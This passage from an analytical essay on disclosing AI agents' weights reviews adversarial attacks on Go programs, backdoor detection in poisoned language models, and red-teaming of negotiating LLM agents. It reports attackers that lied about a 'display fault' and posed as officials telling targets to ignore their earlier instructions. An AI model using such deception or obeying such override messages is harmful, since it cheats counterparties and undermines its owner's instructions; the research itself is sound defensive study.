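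Repair was much harder. Crayton took a working network and changed its action in one state by altering 2 of its 1,218 weights. The model had to find the shortest sequence of opponent actions that exposed the fault, and then correct the weights. It found the sequence in 5 of 18 replies and repaired the network in 4, and its typical repair changed only one weight. A search program did no better, fixing one network in six after 10,000 trials on each. This imbalance favors B, because B can exploit a weak program after reading it, while A's owner has to change it. But the owner could retrain the network instead of editing its weights by hand.

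### Why larger networks are harder to read

Crayton acknowledges that these results might not hold for a network with a million weights. Size may not be the only obstacle, since a large network may not contain a compact program to recover.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied a network of 20,486 weights that plays a simple version of the video game Breakout. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each translated the network into a Python program. Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. But Astra had written this network itself, following an explicit plan. It had made only 815 of the weights nonzero, whereas ordinary training makes nearly all of them nonzero.

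When the researchers trained networks on new games in the usual way, Astra could reconstruct where objects appeared on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra recognized the game and found all nine holes, but concluded that the agent collects a mole by stepping on it. Positions are fairly easy to find because each weight in the first layer belongs to a particular square and type of object. To exploit an agent, B would usually also need to know how the agent acts on what it sees in those squares.

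*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* reports a similar problem with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 accurately calculated some properties of the first and last layers, and worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. But it mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier, and labeled its output for trees "frog". When the author rearranged the outputs of another classifier, Claude found the new groups but misidentified the meaning of every pair it interpreted. It seems to have relied on the usual class order of a well-known dataset.

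Special training does not necessarily solve this. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to simulate small networks from their weights. The model learned to multiply inputs by weights, but not to chain several such steps with the simple functions between them. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is combining the steps rather than getting access to the weights.

Goworek and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to B's problem. They trained small language models of 190 million weights to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra received the weights of a poisoned model and a clean one as text, and had to say which was poisoned. It was right in all 10 attempts when the poisoned examples appeared throughout training. When they appeared only at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, which is not clearly better than guessing. It never found the keyword. In B's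 position, such a reader might have reason to distrust A but would not know how to trigger the flaw or what harm it could do.

In these tests the models mostly had to read the numbers without running the networks. A counterpart with the file can run the network as often as it likes, calculate gradients and train attackers. The failures therefore suggest that B can't learn much about a large network just by reading it, but they are little evidence of how well B could attack it with ordinary software.

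### How far secrecy protects

Even if the owner keeps the weights private, B may be able to work out a simple policy from A's behavior. For comparison with the language model, Crayton wrote a search program that had no access to the weights. It was given the number of states in each program and could query what the network would do after a given history. It recovered 5 of 8 programs with 16 queries and all 8 with 256, and Crayton notes that stronger methods exist. For policies this small, secrecy would only delay B. But the search program could start each query from a fresh history, whereas B cannot reset its history with A and would risk real money in each round.

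For a large network, B may learn more from a similar agent that it can study freely. Wang and colleagues tested this by matching their cyclic attacker, which had trained only on KataGo, against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are far below its 97% against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The attacker's search also still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted its opponents' moves.

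It's hard to say how much of this drop comes from the attacker's lack of access, because Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo may also be less vulnerable to the attack than KataGo.

The Go expert on the team had much more success. After studying the attacker's games, the expert won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on a public Go server, a customized version of KataGo with no connection to the researchers. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. The expert also beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A person who understands the attack can adapt it to a program's replies, and the expert needed neither the weights nor many practice games.

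Wang and colleagues warn that someone could learn an attack on an open system and then use it on a closed one. This does not always work, even between versions of the same program. An attacker that beat the latest KataGo network also did well against an older one, but not against a much earlier one. An attacker trained on that early network did poorly against both later ones.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a series of attackers against successive versions of KataGo and found that the attackers could generally beat earlier versions too. An owner who discloses the newest version of an agent may therefore expose older versions still in use.

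Secrecy should protect A best when its network is unlike any public one and B can rarely interact with it. If A is a lightly adapted version of a public model, B can use the public version to develop its attacks, and A's owner gains much less by withholding the final weights.

### The developer's advantage

Secrecy also gives A's owner an advantage in finding flaws. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attacks help developers more than attackers, because usually only the developers can see inside a system. In their football experiment, an owner who trained an attacker on the victim's activations for 5 million steps would get as far as an outsider without that access would in 50 million. The outsider may never get that many steps if it can only reach the agent through a service the owner controls.

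If the owner discloses the weights, B can also reach the same result in 5 million steps, and can run those steps in private. The owner still has a head start, since it can look for flaws before it discloses anything. But B needs to find only one serious flaw that the owner missed or failed to remove. If the owner gives the weights to many counterparts, together they may also search far more than the owner did.

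The head start helps the owner only if they can fix the weaknesses they find. Casper and colleagues tested this by training a simulated running robot against attackers that had access to the internals of its network. The robot did not become clearly more robust than one trained against attackers without that access. This was a simple control task, so the result may not carry over to larger agents.

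## Whether training can make a policy safe to reveal

If A's owner could remove every serious flaw before disclosure, B would find nothing in the weights to exploit. The third premise of the argument against disclosure is that training cannot remove them all. The most direct evidence comes from attempts to repair KataGo. Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses and then trained new attackers against each one.

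### The cost of a winning attacker

Nobody expects a trained Go network to be an exact minimax strategy, so a more practical measure of its safety is what a successful attack costs. Tseng and colleagues define this cost as the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins at least a chosen share w of its games, without using more computation per move than the victim:

R_w(π_A) = min {cost of training π : π beats π_A in at least a share w of games}.

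An owner could reasonably disclose a flawed policy if R_w, the cost of exploiting it, were higher than anything a counterpart could gain by winning. But experiments can only give an upper bound on R_w, because a successful attack shows only that R_w is no higher than the cost of training that attacker.

Since B can win about half its games by running a copy of A, only a win rate well above one half is a sign of a flaw in A.

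A policy trained to resist a known attack can still lose to a new one. If the owner hands over the retrained policy's weights, B can train a new attacker against that exact policy and look for weaknesses the retraining missed. The owner should therefore plan for new attackers as well as the ones it has already trained against.

### KataGo's own repairs

KataGo's developers began training against the cyclic attack in December 2022. They started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack, so that the network would learn how such positions turn out. As Go players found other versions of the attack, the developers added positions based on those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

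This worked against the original attacker. The project website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a KataGo network from May 2023 beat that attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%), even without search. But after Wang and colleagues continued training the attacker against that network, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked a network from December 2023, which had a year of this training. After a further 1,098 processor-days of training, a cyclic attacker won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits. The attacker made nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and the researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer versions of the attack that worked.

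A second attacker found a flaw unrelated to rings. Most Go rules forbid moves that recreate an earlier whole-board position. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rule against repetition forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead survives. This attacker won 91% of games against a KataGo network using 512 visits, well above the 64 at which the researchers consider that network superhuman.

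KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments. He wrote that the repetition rule almost never affects the right move, and that the same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games. When he switched to a different version of the rule, the network's predictions in these positions did not change, although the result of the game did.

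In February 2024, the developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which built larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

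This last attacker started from the one Wang and colleagues had trained in 2023 and needed only 293 more processor-days of training, about 0.7% of the computation used to train the network it beat. The figure is 9% if the earlier training it built on is included. The lower figure is more relevant to a counterpart that can download an existing attacker.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. Rings of stones differ in size, in the number of free points next to them, in the groups inside and outside them, and in many other ways, which creates far too many combinations to add by hand. People can usually generalize from a few examples, but KataGo's networks seem to need examples of almost every variation.

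The May 2024 network appears to be the newest KataGo version with a published attack of this kind. KataGo's training site lists stronger networks from March and April 2026. They may be harder to exploit, but their greater strength in ordinary games is little evidence of that, since the earlier networks were also far stronger than their attackers.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Hand-written positions cover only attacks that somebody has already found. For their second defense, Tseng and colleagues automated the search for new ones. They started with the KataGo network and the cyclic attacker from the original experiments and repeated two steps for nine rounds:

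1. Freeze the attacker and train KataGo, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze KataGo and train the attacker until it wins most of its games or uses up its computing budget.

At 256 visits, KataGo soon won over 95% of its games against each new attacker, though rarely all of them. The final version also did well against the attackers from earlier rounds. But the attacker trained in the ninth round, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

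All the attackers in the series captured rings of stones. The attacks differed in the position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, but a person could stop each one the same way, by capturing the inner group first.

The defense also made KataGo weaker in normal play. When the original network played the final defended version with 4,096 visits each, the original won 66% of the games. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no fundamental conflict between playing well on average and playing well against an attacker, so this loss may come from their training method. An owner would still have to weigh the lost strength against the added protection.

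The researchers also trained two new attackers that had never played any of the eight intermediate versions of KataGo. The first started from an early stage of the original attacker's training, before it had learned to use rings. It won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train that version. The second started from the finished cyclic attacker and won 91% at the same setting.

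The first of these attackers leads KataGo to build rings that include pairs of stones separated by a one-point gap, which is normally a secure connection. The attacker finally threatens to cut through one gap. KataGo fills the gap, which removes the whole ring's last free point, although it could have captured one of several exposed enemy stones instead.

Disclosing only the finished network and withholding its earlier versions would not have made attacks harder at 512 visits of search. The evidence is less clear with longer search. At 4,096 visits, the two new attackers won only 4% and 5% of games, while the attacker that had trained through all nine rounds won 59%. That attacker also had three to five times as much training in total, so the experiment does not show whether exposure to the earlier versions or the extra training made the difference. An owner who trains a network against attackers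 in this way should in any case keep those attackers private, because the last one is a working attack on the network about to be disclosed.

### Changing the network

KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from neighboring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that would fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer as their third defense. It divides the board into small patches and can relate any patch to any other within one layer.

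The network was trained from scratch through self-play for 563 processor-days. It won two of three games against Go professionals, and the researchers estimate that it matches the best humans at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic attacker, which had not trained against this network, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After about 400 more processor-days of training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

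The researchers concluded that convolution was not the cause and suggested self-play as a likely remaining cause. A network trained only against equally strong copies of itself may encounter too few rings to learn to evaluate them.

Later work gives some reason to doubt that self-play fully explains the weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks, one purely convolutional and one with transformer layers at intervals, on a million games between strong human players. Both played the original cyclic attacker from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network, so a network can have this weakness without any self-play. Rings are probably too rare in human games, as in self-play, for a network to learn to handle them.

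The attack succeeded in only 23.9% of games against the mixed network. That is a large improvement, but the attacker had never trained against this network. KataGo's repaired networks did even better against the original attacker and then lost to new ones. Before relying on the mixed design, an owner would need to test it against attackers trained to beat it.

AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in its notice *Transformers are here* that KataGo has also adopted transformers and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is encouraging, but a dedicated attacker looks for the mistakes that remain.

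The attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained all had only gray-box access, so their results may overstate the effort B would need if it had the weights. Some defenses specifically target attacks that use gradients. In defensive distillation, a second network learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities for each action, which makes its output change more smoothly as the input changes. Schott and colleagues report that such networks remain vulnerable to well-designed attacks, both with and without gradients.

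### Longer search

An owner can also leave the weights unchanged and let the agent search more possibilities before it acts. The table shows how well the attackers did against repaired networks at different amounts of search. The training compute for each attacker includes the compute used to train the earlier attackers it was built from.

| Network | Attacker | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the network's | Attacker's win rate |
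|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger rings | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | New, from an early stage | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
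| After nine rounds | New, from the finished cyclic attacker | 9% | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

The last compute figure is high mainly because the researchers trained the vision transformer only briefly. Most of that compute went into the original cyclic attacker.

More search helped in every case where the researchers measured two levels of it, but how much depended on the flaw. Wu explains that the gift attack relies on a mistake only two or three moves deep, so a fairly short search can expose it. The danger from rings can stay hidden for more moves.

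For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search a network needs to beat a copy of itself with fixed search. The repaired networks needed more extra search than this to beat the strongest attackers, even though these attackers are poor Go players in general.

An owner also can't tell from past attacks how much search is enough. The cyclic attackers that still won against 65,536 visits had trained only against networks using 512 visits or fewer. Other attackers trained under the same limit failed against 4,096 visits, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which attackers would succeed against longer searches. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against long searches.

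The computational burden also falls unevenly. When Tseng and colleagues raised the victim's search from 256 to 1,024 visits, one attacker needed slightly more than four times as much training to keep up. An owner who quadruples the search needs four times as much compute for every move the agent ever makes, whereas the attacker does its extra training only once.

Searching ahead requires a way to predict what will happen after each action. The rules of Go provide one, but a bargaining agent would have to predict B's replies from an imperfect model of B. Longer search could correct some of the agent's mistakes, though errors in the model would limit the benefit.

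### Populations of opponents

Training a network against a varied population of opponents, instead of only copies of itself, should expose more of its weaknesses, and Tseng and colleagues consider this approach promising. One well-known method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), works as follows:

1. Keep a list of policies and record how each does against the others.
2. Treat the choice of policy as a small game, and find an equilibrium mixture of the policies on the list.
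3. Train a new policy to beat that mixture, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat until no new policy gains anything.

If the best responses are exact, the final mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game, and its owner could safely publish it while keeping secret which policy is used in each game. In practice, step 3 relies on training a network, which may miss a flaw, as an early attacker did in the experiments of Timbers and colleagues, so the process can stop with a serious weakness still in place.

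Finding enough strong opponents also takes a lot of compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 processor-days and improving KataGo took 282, so the attackers accounted for about 95% of the total. This suggests that finding varied attacks with less compute would help the defense more than training the defender longer. It also means that blocking an attack takes fairly little compute once somebody has found it.

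*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes two methods that could help. One of them, MAESTRO, trains an agent against a population of opponents in changing environments. It picks combinations of opponent and environment where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve. Samvelyan tested it in a laser tag game and a car racing game, including against specialists trained for one particular level or track. An attacker trained to beat the finished agent would be a harder test than these specialists.

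The other method, MADRID, looks for weaknesses in an agent that is already trained. Samvelyan applied it to TiZero, a strong agent for simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. It repeatedly alters game situations in each cell and saves those where TiZero does worst compared with a reference policy. This produces a varied set of failures, whereas a trained attacker tends to settle on one exploit. An owner could use these failures to repair the agent before disclosing its weights.

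### Equilibrium-seeking training

Training can also aim directly for an equilibrium instead of fixing flaws one at a time. Poker researchers do this with counterfactual regret minimization. After each round, the algorithm calculates the regret for each action, which is how much more that action would have earned than the player's current strategy. The player then chooses each action in proportion to its accumulated positive regret.

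Suppose A plays rock and B plays paper in the first round of rock-paper-scissors, so A gets −1. Paper would have earned A 0 and scissors 1, so A's regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, A therefore plays paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time. A's policy may keep changing, but if both players follow this rule, the average of each player's policies approaches the safe uniform policy. In poker, the method applies the same rule at every decision point.

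With this method, an owner who can calculate both players' average regrets exactly can also bound the loss from disclosure without training any attackers. In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's average regret is at most ε, the exploitabilities of the two average policies add up to at most 2ε.

For the largest games, the owner has to simplify the game or estimate the regrets with a network, whose estimates may be poor in situations that rarely come up in training. Strong play doesn't show that the resulting policy is hard to exploit. Tseng and colleagues note that a program based on counterfactual regret minimization has beaten professional poker players, but Slumbot was also strong and still lost heavily to a specialized attacker.

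DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, approximates an equilibrium by using regularization to prevent cycling in self-play. Stratego's game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's, so size alone does not rule out such methods for Go. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training with DeepNash's approach or PSRO might find the cyclic attack and remove the weakness, but they tested neither in Go. Training would still have to include enough rings of stones for the program to learn how to play them.

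These methods also have their clearest guarantees in two-player zero-sum games, where A gains nothing by earning B's trust. In the data exchange, the only equilibrium of the original game is mutual defection, so a method that finds this equilibrium would produce an agent that is safe to reveal but never cooperates.

### Replacing the policy after disclosure

An owner who can't remove every flaw in advance could keep changing the policy after disclosing it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update the policy while attackers are still learning to exploit it.

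Routine updates did not protect KataGo from the cyclic attacker, but a targeted update did. The attacker, trained against the December 2023 network, also beat the other KataGo networks of the same design, earlier and later, until the developers added its positions to the training. That update worked within months, but the researchers had told the developers about the attack. A counterpart has no reason to disclose its attack and could save it for one very valuable transaction.

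Replacing the policy also undermines the reason for revealing it. Suppose B has checked A's weights and found that A cooperates when B proves that its own real data are on the way. B also thinks there is a probability r that A's owner will substitute a policy that always defects. If B cooperates, it expects

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r.

If B defects, it gets 0 from either policy. B should therefore cooperate only if r is below 2/3. But an owner who can make the substitution unnoticed gains from it, so B should expect it and defect unless something else restrains the owner.

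If the owner can replace a policy at any moment, the counterpart cannot rely on what it found in the file. This makes the policy harder to exploit but also harder to trust. A binding commitment to keep the policy restores trust, but it also lets the counterpart exploit any weakness it finds without worrying that the policy will change.

A's owner could compromise by committing to each policy for a limited time. The period would have to be long enough for B to check the weights and complete the exchange, but too short for B to train a winning attacker. The KataGo results suggest that this would be hard to arrange if B is well equipped. An attack that takes 293 processor-days might take only a few days on a hundred processors, and B could start from an attacker that beat the previous version. The compromise is more promising if the exchange takes seconds and each new policy differs enough from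 the last that old attacks don't carry over. B would then have to check each new policy from the beginning, though, because little of what it learned about the last one would apply.

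## Exploitation where interests partly coincide

The attacker won whenever KataGo lost, so it had no reason to hold back. But in a trade, if B makes A's network fail so badly that the talks collapse, B usually gets nothing. The fourth premise of the argument against disclosure is that a counterpart will have reason to use a flaw. Whether this holds in a trade depends on how much more B can get by using the flaw than by making an ordinary deal.

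### When breaking the other agent does not pay

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have language models bargain over the price of an item. The item costs the seller 43 to produce, and the buyer can pay at most 63. A deal at price p gives the seller p − 43 and the buyer 63 − p, so they have 20 to divide. If they don't agree, both get 0.

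Let A be the seller and B the buyer. An attack that makes A reject every offer would count as a complete success in a zero-sum game, but here it earns B nothing. An attack that makes A accept a price of 44 earns B 19. B therefore wants A to keep working well enough to close the deal, but on terms that favor B.

Exploitation can also shrink the players' combined gain. In the researchers' other game, A starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and B starts with 5 of X and 25 of Y. A values each unit of X at 0.5 and each unit of Y at 2.5, and B's values are the reverse. If they swap 25 X for 25 Y, each gains 50. The most B can gain without leaving A worse off is 60, by taking all 25 of A's X in return for 5 Y. B then gains 10 more than in the even swap, but A gains nothing, so the combined gain falls from 100 to 60.

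In a zero-sum game, B's gain equals A's loss, so exploitability measures both. When interests partly coincide, A's owner has to consider them separately, because B's extra gain determines whether B will bother to exploit A, while A's loss determines how much that matters. If exploiting A takes effort or puts future trade at risk, an extra 10 may not be worth it to B.

A's owner also has no equivalent of a minimax strategy to publish. A can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 0 by never trading at a loss, but an agent that never trades has the same guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove that no policy in these games does best against every opponent. For any policy A might choose, they construct an opponent that accepts a reasonable offer only if it comes with the exact message A is least likely to send. That opponent is contrived, but it shows that a policy can be very cautious and still miss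 almost all the gains from trade.

### Three losses from disclosure

Suppose that without disclosure A and B would settle on a price of 53, which gives each of them 10. Disclosure could make A worse off in three ways.

The first is an induced mistake. B runs A's network on thousands of messages and finds a wording that makes A treat an offer of 30 as if it were 55. A sells at 30, so A gets −13 and B gets 33. A is 23 worse off than with the deal at 53, and would have done better to refuse. This flaw in A's network is like KataGo's failure to recognize rings.

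A may also reveal its reservation price, the worst terms it would accept. B runs the network on possible final offers and finds that A refuses 43 but accepts 44. B then offers 44 just before the deadline, A accepts, and A's payoff falls from 10 to 1. A is right to accept, because 1 is better than the 0 it would get by refusing, so the loss comes entirely from B knowing A's limit.

Keeping the production cost out of the weights only partly protects A. A's owner could supply the cost as a private instruction at the start of each negotiation, so the file would contain only A's general rules. But if B learns from the file that A always opens at 40% above cost, B can calculate from an opening price of 60.2 that the cost is 43.

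Finally, A may reveal that it is ready to yield to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, by Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the local market. Suppose leaving would cost A's owner $200 and the advertisements would cost the owner $500, while B would gain $150 if the owner left. If A is sure B will carry out the threat, yielding is sensible, because A's owner loses $200 instead of $500.

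Before disclosure, B does not know whether A will yield. If B thinks the probability is y and would carry out the threat after a refusal, it expects

150y − 100(1 − y) = 250y − 100,

which is positive only if y is above 0.4. If B thinks y is 0.3, making the threat would cost it $25 on average, so it leaves A alone. If the weights then show that A always yields to such threats, B can expect to gain $150 by making one.

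Training could remove the induced mistake, but A could suffer the other two losses even with an error-free policy. To prevent them, A's owner would have to change what A is willing to accept or hide it from B. A policy that refuses every price below 55 and every threat would do better once B had read it, provided B believed that A was bound to it. This is the gain from a revealed commitment described earlier, an idea that *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining. With this policy, A would lose the deal if B had already committed to paying no more than 50.

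### Threats that do less damage

Real language models do not always weigh threats this carefully. In preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models seemed never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones. Giving in to a pointless threat is an induced mistake, and training could remove it without making A less willing to give in to a real threat.

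The researchers' main proposal, a surrogate goal, limits the damage when an agent refuses a threat. A's owner makes A care as much about B burning $100 as about B spending $100 on advertisements. B can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs B the same and is just as likely to work. If A refuses and B burns the money, A's owner loses nothing instead of $500. But if A yields, its owner still loses $200.

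This works only if B trusts that A treats the two threats alike, so disclosure could help A. The researchers tested several ways of building such an agent on 101 written scenarios. A simple prompt did much worse than fine-tuning or a three-step method in which a model detects the substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary one and responds to the translation. The three-step method relies on code outside the network, so B would need to see that code as well as the weights.

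### Learning an opponent's limits from past deals

B may be able to discover A's limits without access to A's weights. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, an agent saw only the record of earlier negotiations with the same opponent. Before each move, the agent wrote five possible messages. A second language model, imitating the opponent from that record, simulated the rest of the negotiation after each message, and the agent sent the one with the best result.

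The researchers tested this method with models from the Claude, Qwen and Llama families, as buyer and seller in the price game and as first and second mover in the exchange game. In all 12 cases, a model's average payoff was higher with the method than without it, though some gains were small. When two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times with access to their history but without the method, their results mostly did not improve.

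Liu and colleagues also prove that the agent's shortfall from a best response grows at most in proportion to the total error in its model of the opponent. If B had A's weights and saw everything A sees, it could remove that error by replacing its imitation of A with A's actual policy. This would help B most early on, when it has few past deals to learn from. After many deals with a predictable A, the weights might add little.

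### Opponents trained for profit

*Profit is the Red Team*, by Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), tests what happens when a counterpart searches for whatever earns it the most against one particular agent. The attacker was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the targets were six language models, including another copy of GPT-5.2. The attacker's weights stayed fixed while a search program improved its instructions as follows:

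1. Write three variants of each set of instructions in the current pool.
2. Play several games with each variant against the target.
3. Keep the four variants with the highest average profit.
4. Repeat for five rounds and return the best one.

The search used only the attacker's profit to rank the variants. Nobody told it which tactics to try or labeled any message as an attack. In each game, the players could exchange messages for up to ten turns:

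- In ultimatum bargaining, they divided 100, and each had a private cost of 30.
- In bilateral trade, they agreed a price for a service worth 80 to the buyer that cost the seller 40.
- In the public project game, each player would gain 70 if their contributions reached 100. If they fell short, both players got their money back.
- In the auction, each player valued the item at 30 and submitted one sealed bid. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid.

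In the first three games, a successful deal leaves 40 to share, so the attacker can get more than 40 only if the target accepts a loss. The table gives the range of the attacker's average profits across the six targets. Each average comes from 20 games.

| Game | Before the search | After the search | Limit if the target accepts no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | 20.3 to 22.0 | 39.1 to 65.0 | 40 |
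| Bilateral trade | 17.9 to 29.1 | 36.8 to 60.3 | 40 |
| Public project | 14.5 to 21.0 | 30.0 to 70.0 | 40 |
| Auction | 4.5 to 14.5 | 16.8 to 29.2 | No such limit |

The attacker's profit rose against every target in every game. In the first three games, 12 of the 18 average profits after the search were above 40, which hard bargaining alone cannot explain. For example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted an average of 5 out of 100 in ultimatum bargaining, and so lost 25 after its own cost. In the public project game, it paid the full 100 for a benefit of 70 while the attacker paid nothing.

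GPT-5.2 also lost money in ultimatum bargaining, averaging −13.1 to the attacker's 39.1. These averages imply that about a third of the games ended without a deal and that the attacker made about 60 in each of the others. The attacker's high demands evidently lost it some agreements, but the search selected only for average profit, and the completed deals more than made up for the failed ones.

The messages that Wang, Politi and colleagues publish only partly support their claim that the attackers relied mainly on tactics that look like negotiation, such as urgency and plausible constraints, rather than on familiar tricks for overriding a model's instructions. Some messages are ordinary haggling, including low opening offers, proposals for an even split and repeated questions about the seller's lowest price. Others are plainly deceptive. One attacker offered a split of 95 to 5 in its own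 favor and claimed that a display fault had swapped the two numbers. Other attackers posed as officials running a test and told the target to ignore its earlier instructions.

The researchers then had each target model review its worst games and write a short list of rules, which they added to its instructions. In ultimatum bargaining against the same attacker, the targets' average payoffs had ranged from −25.0 to −2.4 before the rules were added, and ranged from 1.6 to 9.3 afterward. The targets no longer lost money on average, but they still got much less than the 20 an even split would have given them. The rules seem to have prevented many of the mistakes without making the targets as good at bargaining as the attacker, although some of the shortfall may come from deals that fell through. In preliminary tests, most of the improved targets also seemed to resist exploitation by newly optimized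 attackers.

The attackers had only black-box access. They saw the target's messages and actions, and the search program received the attacker's profit. Neither used the target's weights, gradients or activations, although several targets have public weights. The experiment therefore does not show that disclosure makes language-model agents easier to exploit. It does support the earlier point that secrecy does little to protect an agent that runs on a widely available model.

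### Shaping an opponent that is still learning

The targets in these experiments did not learn while the attacker was practicing. An agent that keeps learning from its dealings can also be exploited through the way it learns. Opponent shaping is behavior that takes into account how another agent will change in response.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to play repeated games. One copy, an ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20 rounds to increase its own payoff, treating the other player as a fixed part of its environment. The other copy, the shaper, updated only after five such blocks, after seeing the effects of several of the learner's updates, so it could learn to give up some payoff early on if that made the learner easier to exploit later.

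In the researchers' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The table gives average payoffs per round after training. In the matching game, which is zero-sum, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they choose different sides.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
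|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching game | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The learner in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma could have guaranteed itself at least 1 a round by always defecting, but the shaper induced it to make a mistake, and its payoff was 0.10. During training, the shaper first cooperated often, then less often but still enough to keep the learner cooperating, and finally even less.

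The result in chicken has a different explanation. The shaper learned to go straight, and the learner swerved. Swerving against a player that goes straight gives a reward of 1, while a crash gives −5. The learner's policy was therefore a best response to the shaper's, much like yielding to a credible threat, so correcting errors in the learner's play would not have helped it.

Shaping can also benefit both sides. In the stag hunt, two players get 4 each if both hunt the stag, but a player that hunts it alone gets nothing. Two ordinary learners usually both hunted hares, which gave them 1 each. When a learner was paired with a shaper, the two consistently hunted the stag together. In the last game, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and both players ended up cooperating. These results suggest that a counterpart that can shape a learner will exploit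 or help it, depending on which gives the counterpart the higher payoff.

The shaper saw only the previous round's actions and a count of past outcomes, not the learner's weights or learning rule. Garcia Segura and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method, learning with opponent-learning awareness, which assumes that the shaper knows how its opponent learns. Disclosing the training method along with the weights would supply that knowledge, but the experiment did not test whether this would make the shaper more effective. The experiment also used only one small model, which chose between two actions and could not send messages.

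Continually updating the agent may defend against attacks on fixed weights, but it helps a shaper that can predict or steer the updates. An owner could avoid this by updating the agent only on data that B did not influence.

### Disclosure on condition

A could limit the losses that training cannot remove by revealing its private information only to a counterpart that has already committed not to misuse it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study this arrangement in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. They extend the program game so that each player's program reads the other's before deciding how to act and whether to disclose private information.

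In their main example, two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Suppose a strong country 2 would win a war with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.3, war costs each side 0.1, and country 1 thinks both cases are equally likely.

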